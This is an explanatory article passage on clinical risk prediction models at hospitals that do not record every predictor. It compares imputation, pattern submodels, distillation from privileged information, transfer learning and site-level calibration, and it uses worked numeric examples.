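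Averages may be good enough when the missing predictors are weak. In *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) found that entering the median in cardiovascular models worked about as well as more complex methods unless the missing predictor was very important, such as age. The Utrecht results are consistent with this. When Nijman and colleagues deleted age and sex, averages gave a c-statistic of 0.61 and estimates that used the extra variables gave 0.69. Every hospital records its patients' ages, but a model in another field might depend just as heavily on a scan or blood test that some hospitals do not collect.

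The last three rows of the table are closer to the situation of a hospital that has never measured the predictors. In these rows, the model ranked patients almost as well, but its predicted risks became too low. The other group had far fewer smokers (9% against 28%) and people on blood pressure drugs (18% against 66%), so the software filled in values that made patients look too healthy. The extra variables also helped less, partly because the other group's records had only five of the ten.

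In a further test, Nijman and colleagues also took the prediction model from elsewhere, using the published Framingham score. Its c-statistic was 0.628 with no data missing. Across all their patterns of missing data, it averaged 0.610 when missing values were filled in with averages and 0.614 when they were estimated using the extra variables. The calibration intercept was slightly further from zero with the extra variables. A hospital that imports both its model and its imputation equations may therefore gain little from using the extra variables.

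### A separate model for each combination of predictors

Pattern submodels avoid estimating anything. The developer fits one model for each combination of predictors that a patient might have, and the software picks the one that matches the patient's record. Suppose that age is always known but lactate and oxygen saturation may be missing. Four invented formulas cover every case:

| Predictors recorded | Score |
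|---|---|
| Age, lactate, oxygen | −5.1 + 0.028 × age + 0.25 × lactate + 0.8 if oxygen is low |
| Age, lactate | −5 + 0.03 × age + 0.3 × lactate |
| Age, oxygen | −4.6 + 0.036 × age + 1.1 if oxygen is low |
| Age | −4.4 + 0.042 × age |

For a 60-year-old with low oxygen and no lactate result, the software uses the third formula, which gives a score of −1.34 and a risk of about 21%. If the laboratory later reports a lactate of 4, the software switches to the top formula and the risk falls to about 17%, because 4 is lower than usual for someone of that age with low oxygen. The coefficients for age and low oxygen are both larger when lactate is missing.

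The number of formulas doubles with each predictor that may be missing. The 11 predictors that the Vietnamese hospitals lacked would give 2,048 combinations of recorded and missing predictors. Mercaldo and Blume note that only a small fraction of the possible combinations usually occur. A hospital that never records any of the 11 needs just one formula to handle their absence, which is an ordinary reduced model.

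Mercaldo and Blume fit each formula only to patients with exactly that combination of predictors. Their argument is that the overall prediction error is the average of the errors in each group, weighted by the group's size. If 70% of patients have a lactate result and a Brier score of 0.10, and the rest have a Brier score of 0.14, the overall score is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.112. The way to minimise the total is to minimise each part, which means fitting each formula to its own patients. (The argument does not apply to the AUROC, which also compares patients from different groups with each other.)

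Pattern submodels were tested in simulations and in SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 patients at several hospitals, where the models predicted a score for how disturbed a patient's physiology was on the third day. They generally predicted better than models that filled in missing values with zeros, averages or multiple imputation. The size of the improvement depended on how strongly the missing variables predicted the outcome and on why they were missing. Multiple imputation could do about as well when the chance that a value was missing depended only on recorded facts.

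The advantage arises because the absence of a test is itself informative, which also makes pattern submodels risky to use at another hospital. In the earlier example of selective lactate testing, a submodel fitted to untested patients correctly estimates their risk at 12% at the hospital where clinicians chose whom to test. At a similar hospital that tests nobody, 12% is too low because the untested patients are the whole group, whose average risk is 15%.

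Some combinations may also be too rare for the developer to fit a model. In that case, Mercaldo and Blume fit the formula to every patient who has at least the required predictors, ignoring any other predictors. This supplies more data but loses the advantage of fitting each formula only to patients with that exact combination.

### Using the same method from development to deployment

Developers, evaluators and hospital software may each fill in missing values differently. This can make predictions worse even if each method is reasonable alone. Suppose developers use measured lactates to estimate the age coefficient of 0.03, and the hospital then enters the average lactate for patients without a result. For those patients the coefficient should be 0.042, so their predicted risks vary too little with age. If the developers had also entered the average for patients without a result, the coefficient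 would have been between the two values.

*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) examines which combinations of these methods work together. The researchers simulated 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for testing. Each patient had two predictors, one of them sometimes missing, and 20% of patients had the outcome. They varied the share of missing values (10%, 20% or 50%), the correlation between the predictors, how strongly the incomplete one predicted the outcome, and why its values were missing. Values could be missing purely by chance, or the chance of a value being missing could depend on the other predictor, the value itself, the outcome or a mixture of these. The reason could also change between development and testing. They ran each of the 600 resulting scenarios 100 times.

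They considered five plans for deployment: requiring every predictor, entering averages for missing values, regression imputation, multiple imputation without the outcome, and pattern submodels. For each plan, they asked which development method came closest to the true model's performance, and which way of handling missing values during testing correctly estimated performance at the hospital.

If the hospital will use the model only for patients with complete data, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators use either complete records or multiple imputation that includes the outcome. These approaches worked in most scenarios but failed when the missing value itself influenced whether anyone recorded it. In that case, no method of filling gaps in the test data correctly estimated performance with complete data. This problem is common in hospitals because testing is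 often selective.

If the hospital will accept missing values, their advice is to choose the method for handling them at deployment first, then use the same method in development and testing. Mismatches particularly damaged calibration. Multiple imputation without the outcome gives a biased coefficient by ordinary statistical standards, but it was still the best way to develop a model for a hospital that planned to impute that way. For practical use, they favour regression imputation or pattern submodels, because developers can publish the equations and hospitals can run them without the original data.

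Tsvetanova and colleagues then studied 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom (3.1%) died within 90 days. The model had 12 predictors. A measure of how well the lungs transfer gas was missing for 18% of patients, and BMI and creatinine were each missing for about 9%. The team developed models on 100 resampled versions of the data and tested them on the original. Testing a model with regression imputation gave a good estimate of how it would perform with multiple imputation, and vice versa. Testing with averages, complete records only or pattern submodels gave quite different results from either. The differences might have been larger if more values had been missing, but the registry had removed every variable with over 20% of values missing before the team received the data.

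In both parts of the study, the accuracy of a test depended mainly on how the evaluators filled gaps in the data, and much less on how the developers had. Someone testing an existing model should therefore fill gaps exactly as the hospital's software will, whatever the developers did. The developers of QRISK, the British cardiovascular score, used multiple imputation with the outcome included, but the score itself replaces a patient's missing values with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite this mismatch and suggest that such a score should ideally have two versions, one for patients with complete data and one for the rest.

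Their definition counts a test as unbiased whenever it uses the same method as deployment, so that part of the result is true by construction. The simulations also assume that the test patients come from the population where the hospital will use the model, and no scenario has more than half of the values missing. Neither condition holds when a hospital never records a predictor, because all of its values are missing and the data that link it to the other predictors have to come from a different population.

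### Predictors that a hospital never records

Researchers who pool data from several cohorts often face this problem, because some cohorts never measured a predictor that others did. In their work on pre-eclampsia, Allotey and colleagues avoided it by testing each model only in cohorts that had all its predictors. Others have tried to estimate the missing values using data from the cohorts that measured them.

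*Imputation of systematically missing predictors in an individual participant data meta-analysis* (Jolani, Debray and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that starts with the studies that measured Z. Analysts fit a regression that estimates Z from the other variables, allowing the relation to differ between studies, and calculate how much it differs. For a study without Z, the software draws one plausible relation from that range and uses it to draw a value of Z for each patient. It repeats this several times so that the results reflect uncertainty about both the relation in that study and each patient's value.

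Suppose three hospitals have measured Z and found it in 20%, 30% and 50% of patients with the same X. If the risk is 40% with Z and 10% without it, the average risks for these patients are 16%, 19% and 25%. For a fourth hospital that has never measured Z, the best guess for the average risk is 20%, but the true figure could easily be as low as 16% or as high as 25%. An imputation that pools the three hospitals and ignores their differences would also give about 20%, but would make that estimate look much more certain.

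Jolani and colleagues illustrated their method with 13 studies of deep vein thrombosis and concluded that it can substantially improve estimates of how much studies differ. In *Methods for Handling Missing Variables in Risk Prediction Models* (2016), Held, Kessels and colleagues compared several methods in nine cohorts of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Multiple imputation with a separate intercept for each cohort did best.

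In the Swedish National Study on Aging and Care, three of the four sites measured older people's walking speed, a strong predictor of death, but the site in Blekinge did not. Thiesmeier, Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple imputation of systematically missing data on gait speed*, simulated 1,000 versions of the study with known effects of walking speed on five-year mortality. They removed walking speed from the simulated Blekinge data, imputed it in three ways and checked how closely each method recovered those effects. A method based on quantiles was off by less than 1%, and two standard methods were off by roughly 3% to 10%. In the real data, the AUROC was between 0.841 and 0.843 with Blekinge's imputed values included, and 0.840 with only the three complete sites.

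A hospital should expect worse results than these at the bedside. The imputation used each person's outcome, which is legitimate when building a model but impossible when making a prediction, because the outcome is not yet known. The simulation also assumed that walking speeds in Blekinge matched the average of the other three sites and that speed had the same effect on mortality everywhere. But the three sites differed widely: the share of people who walked faster than 1.2 metres per second was 21% at one, 49% at another and 68% at the third. Blekinge may not have been average, since 44% of its participants had trouble with everyday tasks such as shopping or housework, compared with 24% to 28% elsewhere.

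Sometimes the other sites have no data on certain kinds of patient. *Externally validated models for first diagnosis and risk of progression* describes a test of a knee osteoarthritis model in a cohort that had not recorded knee swelling. The researchers averaged the model's predictions over people in the development data who had the same values of the other predictors. They had to leave out people in the new cohort who had no match.

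Imputing a predictor that was never recorded can also make a model look better than it is. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies of bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. They repeatedly fitted a model to 13 of the studies and tested it on the one left out. Six studies had never recorded the size of the aneurysm, and one, from Utrecht, lacked three of the model's six predictors. They had filled these gaps by imputing across all 14 studies at once. They warn that this may blur the differences between studies and overstate performance where a predictor is completely missing. The imputed values follow the patterns of the other studies, so the model is partly tested on data that resemble its own development data. The c-statistic for Utrecht was 0.76, slightly above the overall average of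 0.74, but this is weak evidence of how well the model would perform there with real measurements.

A hospital can reduce its dependence on other sites by measuring the missing predictor for a short time. When Nijman and colleagues added 1,500 local patients to the 3,880 from the other group, the calibration intercept with five values missing fell from 0.26 to 0.17, compared with 0.04 when they used local data alone. They pooled the two groups without weighting them, so giving the local patients more weight might have helped further. Their imputation model does not use outcomes, so a hospital could collect this sample without following anyone up. It would have to measure a random sample, or everyone who arrives in certain weeks, because if it used only patients whom clinicians chose to test, the estimates for everyone else would be too high.

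## Can a model learn from variables the hospital will never have?

Imputation fills in a value for the missing predictor, Z, when a doctor wants a prediction. Other methods use Z only during development. The research hospital has Z for its patients, so developers can use it to learn more about how the other predictors, X, relate to risk. The finished model needs only X, so any hospital that records X can run it.

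Computer scientists call data that is available only during training privileged information. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in biopsy images. During training, the program can also use an oncologist's written report on each image, but new images will come without one. Imputing the missing report would mean predicting it from the image, which is probably harder than telling cancerous from healthy tissue.

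### A teacher and a student

Their method adapts distillation, a technique for copying the behaviour of a large, slow model into a small, fast one. It has three steps:

1. Fit a model that uses Z, called the teacher, to patients at the research hospital.
2. Use the teacher to calculate a risk for each of those patients.
3. Fit a reduced model, called the student, that takes only X. It learns partly from the patients' outcomes and partly from the teacher's risks.

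For a yes-or-no outcome, the third step amounts to replacing each patient's outcome with a blend:

target = (1 − λ) × outcome + λ × teacher's risk

The developer chooses λ, with 0 giving an ordinary reduced model and 1 giving a student that learns from the teacher alone. In the invented model for severe infection, a 60-year-old with a lactate of 4 has a risk of 12%. With λ at 0.5, the student's target for this patient is 0.56 if the patient died and 0.06 if the patient survived. The target for a survivor of the same age with a lactate of 1 is 0.03. The student never receives the lactate values, but its targets still reflect that the survivor with the higher lactate was in more danger.

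The original method also divides the teacher's score by a "temperature" before converting it to a probability. A temperature of 2 would change the score of −2 to −1, raising the risk from 12% to 27%. A higher temperature can help a program that sorts images into many categories, because it makes small probabilities easier to learn from. In a clinical model it would push low risks far too high, so the temperature should stay at 1.

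### Why a teacher helps when patients are few

Whether a particular patient dies is partly a matter of chance, which can distort the estimated risks in a small sample. A teacher model can average out some of this random variation.

Suppose the bedside sign is the student's only predictor in the development setting of the two-hospital example. The true risk there is 40% with Z, 10% without it and 25% for patients with the sign. If the developers have 200 patients, about 64 will have the sign. If they estimate the risk by counting the outcomes among those 64, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points.

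A teacher that uses Z learns from all 200 patients. It estimates one risk for all patients with Z and another for all patients without it, and the student averages these risks over the 64 patients with the sign. The standard error falls to about 4.5 points, roughly what the developers would get by counting outcomes in a sample of 290 patients.

The teacher can also calculate risks for patients whose outcomes are unknown, as long as their records include Z. Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe this as an extension of the method. With thousands of such patients, the standard error in the example would fall to about 4 points, because the student could estimate almost exactly how common Z is among patients with the sign.

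These gains shrink as the sample grows. With 20,000 patients, the standard error is about half a percentage point for both estimates, and both approach 25%. Like a model run on imputed values, the student uses only X, so it can't be more accurate than the best possible reduced model. Distillation can only reduce the number of patients needed to approach that limit.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from learning theory. A teacher helps most when data are scarce, when the privileged data allow a simple and accurate teacher, and when the student learns faster from the teacher's probabilities than from yes-or-no outcomes. They assume the last condition without proving it, though they give reasons to expect it.

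### When a teacher changes nothing or does harm

It might seem safest to give the teacher every predictor, X as well as Z. But if both models are ordinary logistic regressions fitted to the same patients, the student is then identical to the reduced model that the developers would have fitted without a teacher. Logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every predictor x in the model,

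sum of x × (outcome − predicted risk) = 0

The student's coefficients depend on the outcomes only through one sum for each of its predictors, which adds up the predictor's value times the outcome across patients. The teacher's predicted risks give the same sums, so fitting the student to those risks instead of the outcomes produces the same coefficients.

The teacher improves the student only if it has some advantage over the student's own data. It may have been trained on more patients, it may calculate risks for patients whose outcomes are unknown, or it may rest on a simplifying assumption. The example assumed that the sign adds nothing to the prediction once Z is known.

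A wrong assumption does harm. Suppose the sign does carry information of its own, so that the risks are as follows:

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z present | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Z absent | 18% | 8% | 10% |

A teacher that uses only Z still predicts risks of 40% and 10%, and a student that learns only from this teacher still predicts a 25% risk for patients with the sign, whose true risk is 31.5%. Training on more patients would not correct this error, but setting λ to 0.5 would halve it by giving the real outcomes some weight.

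*Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies measurements taken after the prediction but before the outcome. For example, a research hospital might repeat its measurements every day, while the model has to predict the outcome on admission. The method predicts the second day's values from the first day's, the third day's from the second day's, and so on up to the outcome, then multiplies the coefficients. If one extra unit on the first day goes with 0.8 extra units on the second, and each of those adds 0.5 to the predicted outcome, the combined coefficient is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

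They prove that, under strict conditions, this chain is never worse on average than direct linear regression on the admission data. All the relationships must be straight lines with bell-shaped random variation, and each day's values must affect the future only through the next day's. In the paper's counterexample, the second day's value is the square of the first, and the outcome is the square root of the second day's value, so the outcome rises in a straight line with the first day's value. Direct regression gets this right, but a chain of two straight lines does not.

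Training a linear student with the chain as its teacher gives a weighted average of the direct and chained coefficients, so λ balances the chance error of the direct coefficients against the possible bias of the chained ones. On real data, including two clinical datasets, Karlsson and colleagues found that the later measurements improved predictions in several cases and worsened them in some others.

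Distillation also does not correct for differences between hospitals. Like any reduced model from the development setting, the student would still predict a 25% risk for patients with the sign at the new site, where their true risk is 34%.

### Combining hospitals with different predictors

Transfer learning uses data from one setting to improve a model for another. Most of its methods assume that every hospital has the same predictors, but researchers have begun to work on hospitals that record different ones.

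Zheng, Huang and Zhao (2026) drop this assumption in *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression*, but they address the reverse of the usual problem. In their setting, the hospital that needs the model records all the predictors but has few patients, while the other hospitals have more patients but lack some of the predictors. A hospital that has just started measuring lactate could be in this position.

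Their method fills in the missing predictors at the other hospitals from the recorded ones, using relationships estimated wherever both are available. It then gives more weight to outside patients whose outcomes fit a rough model from the target hospital, discards those who fit it badly, and fits one linear model to everybody who remains. In one set of simulations, the target had 20 patients and ten other sources had 70 each. The first of five predictors was recorded for all 720 patients, but the fifth was recorded for only the 90 at the target and one source. The method estimated the coefficients more accurately than fitting a model to the target's data alone, although the error was larger for the fifth coefficient than for the first. Simply pooling all the patients did badly in most settings.

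The method therefore lets hospitals with fewer tests help build a full model, but it doesn't let them use one. Zheng and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Chang and colleagues that imputes predictors missing at the target, using relationships learned at the source. This requires the relationships to be similar at the target, which Zheng and colleagues consider hard to verify and often untrue.

### When the site has outcomes but not the predictor

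*Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) addresses the case where a predictor is missing for everyone in the target population. The method requires outcomes and the other predictors from both the source and target populations, but the missing predictor only from the source.

Their key assumption is that the absent predictor relates to the outcome and to the recorded predictors in the same way at both places. More exactly, among patients with the same outcome and the same X, each value of Z must be equally common:

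P(Z | Y, X, development setting) = P(Z | Y, X, deployment site)

This condition differs from the one for transporting a full model, which requires patients with the same X and Z to have the same risk in both settings. The two-hospital example satisfies the transport condition but violates this one, because half of the patients with the outcome in the development setting have Z, compared with 80% at the new site.

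One half of Zhao and Wang's method reweights the source patients until their outcomes and recorded predictors match the target's. In the example, the outcome occurs in 16% of patients in the development setting and 25% at the new site, so each source patient with the outcome would count as about 1.56 patients and each source patient without it as 0.89. After reweighting, the estimated risks at the new site would be 54% with Z and 16% without Z, but the true risks are still 40% and 10%.

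The assumption is more plausible for diagnosis. If an infection raises C-reactive protein by about the same amount everywhere, and two hospitals differ only in how many infected patients they see, then levels of the protein among infected patients will have the same distribution at both. The assumption is less plausible when Z causes a later outcome and is more common at one hospital.

The other half of the method imputes Z from the outcome and the recorded predictors. The combined estimate approaches the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the imputation model is correct, but it still depends on the key assumption. When Zhao and Wang gradually broke that assumption in simulations, the errors of the combined method grew, as did those of each half alone.

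They also tested it on 7,919 British volunteers, with body mass index as the outcome and a genetic score for it as the hidden predictor. They treated people under 65 as the source and older people as the target, then deleted the older people's genetic scores.

| How the genetic score's effect in older people was estimated | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| From their real scores | 1.016 |
| Taken unchanged from younger people | 1.202 |
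| Reweighting alone | 1.203 |
| Imputation alone | 1.018 |
| Both combined | 1.018 |

The combined method recovered the coefficient almost exactly, but so did imputation alone. Both groups also came from one study that measured everything the same way, which is an easier test than moving a model between hospitals.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would be of limited use at the bedside, because it estimates the coefficients of a linear model that includes Z, and a doctor would still need the patient's Z to apply that model. Zhao and Wang say that extending the method to models such as logistic regression needs further work. A hospital that already has local outcomes can fit a reduced model to them directly, without assuming anything about Z. The method may be more useful for estimating how much Z would matter at a hospital deciding whether to buy the test.

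### When hospitals record the same predictor at different rates

A blank in a patient's record can look the same as a "no". *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a health provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for covid-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many of the patients not marked as vaccinated had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump even though the patients had not changed.

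Suppose 20% of patients at two hospitals have diabetes, and the risk of some outcome is 30% with diabetes and 10% without. The first hospital records every diagnosis, while the second records a random half of them. Patients with no diagnosis on record have a risk of 10% at the first hospital. At the second, this group includes some people with diabetes, so its risk is 12.2%. A model trained at the first hospital would predict an average risk of 12% at the second, where the true average is 14%.

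Zhou and colleagues correct for this without using outcomes from the second hospital. They compare how often the diagnosis appears in each set of records (20% and 10%), randomly delete half of the first hospital's recorded diagnoses, and refit the model. The refitted model predicts 12.2% for patients with no recorded diagnosis. Deletion cannot work when the second hospital records the diagnosis more often than the first, but for linear models a formula covers both cases. If the second hospital never recorded diabetes, the procedure would delete every diabetes entry and produce an ordinary reduced model.

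The correction assumes that the two hospitals' patients are alike and that entries are lost purely at random. If diabetes were really half as common at the second hospital, and its records were complete, the method would make the same deletions and turn a correct 10% into 12.2%. Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by marking which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues show that the best prediction rule then stays the same when recording rates change, provided that the patients are alike and the gaps depend only on facts that both hospitals always record.

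The correction worked well on simulated data that met its assumptions, but not on real records. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two intensive care hospitals in the eICU database, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients.

| Linear model | AUROC at hospital 1 | AUROC at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other, unadjusted | 0.593 | 0.576 |
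| Trained at the other, adjusted by formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Trained at the other, adjusted by deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |

Both adjustments lowered the AUROC at both hospitals. The formula also roughly tripled the average squared error, from 0.143 to 0.439 at the first hospital and from 0.122 to 0.373 at the second. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given an error of about 0.09. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hospitals probably had different patients and that doctors had chosen whom to test, either of which breaks the assumptions. The deletion method was unsuitable because the new hospital recorded some of the predictors more often than the old one.

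### Small hospitals that borrow from large ones

Methods that use local outcomes have done better on real patients. *Transfer Learning with Distance Covariance for Random Forest* (Li and Paul, 2025) uses data from large American hospitals to build models for smaller ones in the same database. The source data came from 35,737 intensive care patients at hospitals with more than 250 beds. One target group had 3,428 patients, mostly at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, and the other had 10,787 patients at hospitals with 100 to 249 beds. All the hospitals had the same predictors, including vital signs, level of consciousness, blood glucose and the diagnosis on admission.

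The method first fits a random forest to the large hospitals' patients and applies it to the small hospitals' patients. It then calculates each patient's residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted risk. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a residual of 0.9 if they die and −0.1 if they survive. The method then fits a second, simpler forest to predict the residuals, mainly from the predictors most closely related to them, and adds the two forests' predictions to get the final one. If patients who need a lot of oxygen die more often at small hospitals than the first forest predicts, the second forest can raise their predicted risk without changing other patients' predictions.

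This arrangement suits a correction that involves only a few predictors, because a small sample is enough to learn it. It could also help with a missing predictor, though Li and Paul did not test that. The first forest would be a reduced model from the research hospital, which would predict 16% in the two-hospital example. The residuals would average 9 percentage points, so the second forest would raise the prediction to 25%.

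For both groups of small hospitals, the combined model ranked patients better than a random forest trained only on the group's own data. The improvement was greater for the smallest hospitals and generally persisted as Li and Paul varied the number of local training patients from 100 upwards. But these results come from treating each group as one hospital. At individual hospitals, the simpler version of the method did better in most cases but not all, and the results were too noisy to show a clear trend. The main comparison also leaves out the easiest option for a small hospital, which is to use the large hospitals' model unchanged.

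### What 50 or 100 local patients can buy

Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, measured the value of local patients' data one site at a time. They studied 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten American Alzheimer's centres, 534 of whom developed dementia. The share who developed dementia ranged from 12.3% to 43.8% across centres. Every centre recorded the same five predictors (age, sex, education, a cognitive test score and a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease), so the study measures what local patients' data add when no predictor is missing.

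The researchers treated each centre in turn as the new site. They fitted three types of model at each of the other centres, and again to all of those centres' patients together. They then used 50, 75 or 100 patients from the new site to weight the models in a combined prediction, and fitted more candidate models to those same patients. For comparison, they combined only models fitted to the pooled patients from all the centres, choosing the weights with the same local patients.

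At six of the ten centres, the multisite combination had a lower error than the pooled version as local patients were added. At three it made little difference, and at one the pooled version was better. The two clearest improvements that they report, in Brier scores averaged over the follow-up period, were:

| Centre | Multisite, no local patients | Multisite, up to 100 local patients | Pooled version |
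|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.141 |
| I | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

(Centre E had only 124 patients, and the researchers kept 30% of them for testing, so its "100" was really about 87.)

At Centre E, the multisite version was worse than the pooled one until it could use data from local patients. The same happened in simulations with large differences between sites, where the multisite error without local patients was 0.103, compared with 0.080 for pooling. With 25 local patients and moderate differences between sites, the multisite error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for models fitted only to those patients. With 150 local patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. A small number of local patients is not enough to fit a good new model, but it can be enough to show which existing models suit the site.

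Bayly and colleagues suggest that the method works best when one of the other centres closely resembles the new one. Their simulations support this, but the results from real centres are mixed. Among the examples they give, Centre G had the closest match but gained almost nothing, and Centre B improved despite having the most distant match.

A sample of 50 patients may also include few outcomes. At the centre with the lowest rate of dementia, about six of the 50 would develop it. Collecting these outcomes also takes time, since the evaluation ran from about one year to six years after the first visit. A hospital could gather the same information in weeks for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Yang and colleagues needed about 360 patients in Ho Chi Minh City to retrain their covid-19 network.

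### Why local outcomes are still necessary

Each method replaces some missing information with an assumption that a hospital cannot fully check from its recorded predictors. Zhou and colleagues' adjusted models had no obvious fault until the researchers compared the models' predictions with deaths at the new hospital.

A modest sample can reveal a large error in predicted risk. If the true risk in a group is 25%, usually between 17% and 33% of a sample of 100 patients will have the outcome. A sample of that size would often be enough to show that a prediction of 16% is too low, but not to tell a risk of 25% from one of 20%.

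A model cannot be tested fairly on the patients used to adapt it, because it already fits them. A hospital with 100 outcomes therefore has to divide them between adapting and testing, or use cross-validation. Bayly and colleagues set aside between 37 and 74 people at each centre for testing. At the centre with the lowest rate of dementia, only about nine people in the test group would have developed it, too few to estimate the model's accuracy there with any confidence.

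## How should a hospital or health system choose?

Accuracy alone does not settle the choice between a full and a reduced model, because a health system is also responsible for patients who would get no prediction. One procedure that counts everybody has four steps:

1. List which predictors each site records, and for which patients.
2. Compare the full and reduced models on the same patients, at the sites that can run both.
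3. Check calibration at every site that would use either model.
4. Compare the net benefit of each policy across the whole population served, including patients at sites left without a model.

### Listing predictors and comparing models

For each predictor, the list should show what share of patients have a value, how those patients differ from the rest, which device and unit the site uses, and when the result arrives. A blood test is no use as a predictor if the result comes back after the doctor has to decide.

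The PROBAST+AI checklist by Moons and colleagues separates the quality of a model's development from its applicability, which is how well its patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A clinic that cannot measure one of the predictors has good reason to rate applicability as a high concern, even if the model was developed well and has a high AUROC.

Missing inputs can exclude many patients, even in research data. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that PREDICT v3, a model of survival after breast cancer, could give no estimate for about a quarter of patients in one dataset because their records lacked a required input.

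Analysts can run both models on the same patients at sites that record every predictor. If only some patients there have the test, the comparison holds only for patients like them. For values that are still missing, Riley and colleagues advise evaluators to test mainly the method that the developers recommended, or several plausible methods if the developers recommended none.

Moons and colleagues advise reviewers to assess a study that adds a predictor to an existing model as a development study, and the same reasoning applies to a study that removes a predictor.

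### Checking calibration at each site

A site without the test can still compare the reduced model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that every site should do this before using a model and regularly afterwards. It suggests starting in "silent mode", in which the software stores its predictions and analysts later compare them with patients' outcomes.

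Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. The company has since said it will adapt the new version to each site's patients.

Youssef and colleagues caution against relying on results from a similar hospital, as a small hospital might prefer to do. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and working practices. Singh and colleagues' intensive care results support this caution, since differences between hospitals' data were only weakly related to the loss in performance.

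Calibration matters most near the treatment threshold. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested had a poor calibration slope because it overestimated risks above about 20%. Doctors would probably treat those patients the same way whether their risk was 30% or 50%. The predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where a decision is more likely to depend on the exact figure. At every threshold, the model also had a higher net benefit than treating everyone. A poor slope is therefore a reason to look at the whole calibration curve before rejecting a model.

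### An example with ten hospitals

Riley and colleagues say that evaluators should choose the treatment threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients. The health system also needs to know the net benefit of usual care. Analysts can calculate it from the treatments that doctors gave without a model, counting treated patients who had the outcome as true positives. This works badly if treatment prevents the outcome, because successfully treated patients are then counted as false positives.

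Suppose that a health system has ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each, and that only four of them measure a test that the full model requires. All the figures in this example are invented. The net benefit per patient is 0.060 with the full model, 0.045 with the reduced model and 0.020 with usual care. Using the full model only where hospitals measure the test gives a total of

4,000 × 0.060 + 6,000 × 0.020 = 360

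The table gives each policy's total, first for a reduced model that works equally well at every hospital. The second set of totals is for a reduced model that is miscalibrated at the six hospitals without the test, where its net benefit falls to 0.015.

| Policy | Reduced model works everywhere | Reduced model miscalibrated at six hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Full model where measured, usual care elsewhere | 360 | 360 |
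| Reduced model everywhere | 450 | 270 |
| Full model where measured, reduced model elsewhere | 510 | 330 |

If the reduced model works everywhere, restricting the full model to four hospitals is the worst policy. Restriction would beat the reduced model only if a share p of patients were at hospitals with the test, where

0.060 × p + 0.020 × (1 − p) > 0.045

This requires p to be above 62.5%, so at least seven of the ten hospitals would have to measure the test.

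That figure matters only if the system must choose between restriction and a single reduced model. Using both models is better than using the reduced model alone if the full model performs better at the hospitals with the test, and better than restriction if the reduced model improves on usual care at the others. A system might still want one formula because it is easier to maintain and because patients who move between hospitals would not get a new risk estimate just because the formula changed. In the example, using only the reduced model lowers net benefit by 60 units compared with using both, and the entire loss occurs at the four hospitals that already measure the test.

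Miscalibration reverses the ranking, because the reduced model's net benefit at the six hospitals is then 0.015, below the 0.020 of the usual care it replaces. Patients there are worse off with the model, but a comparison with treating nobody would not show this, since 0.015 is still above zero. Restriction is then the best of the three policies until the six hospitals have recalibrated the reduced model, which they could run in silent mode in the meantime.

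One hospital may not have enough data to tell which column applies. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the reduced model flags 395 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have the outcome. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.315/9 = 0.045, but the 95% uncertainty interval runs from about 0.027 to 0.063. Pooling data from all six hospitals would narrow the interval to between 0.038 and 0.052.

### Why pooled results can mislead

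The pooled figure of 0.045 could come from four hospitals at 0.060 and two at 0.015. The best policy would then be to use the reduced model at the four and keep usual care at the other two, for a total of 520 instead of 510. The gain is small, but the pooled result would have hidden the harm to patients at two hospitals.

A study of prediction sets shows this problem in real data. A prediction set is the software's list of plausible outcomes for a patient. For deaths in hospital, it can contain survival, death, both or neither. Conformal prediction uses patients with known outcomes to choose a cut-off, so that the set includes the actual outcome for a target share of patients, such as 90%. With one cut-off for everybody, the set might include the actual outcome for 94% of patients who had a certain test and 86% of those who did not.

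In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement. They chose the measurement whose recording rate varied most across a separate group of hospitals. They tested three types of model on 106,488 intensive care records from 82 American hospitals in eICU, and on 58,879 patients from six care units at the single hospital behind MIMIC-IV. For each test, they used the result for whichever of the two patient groups was further from the 90% target.

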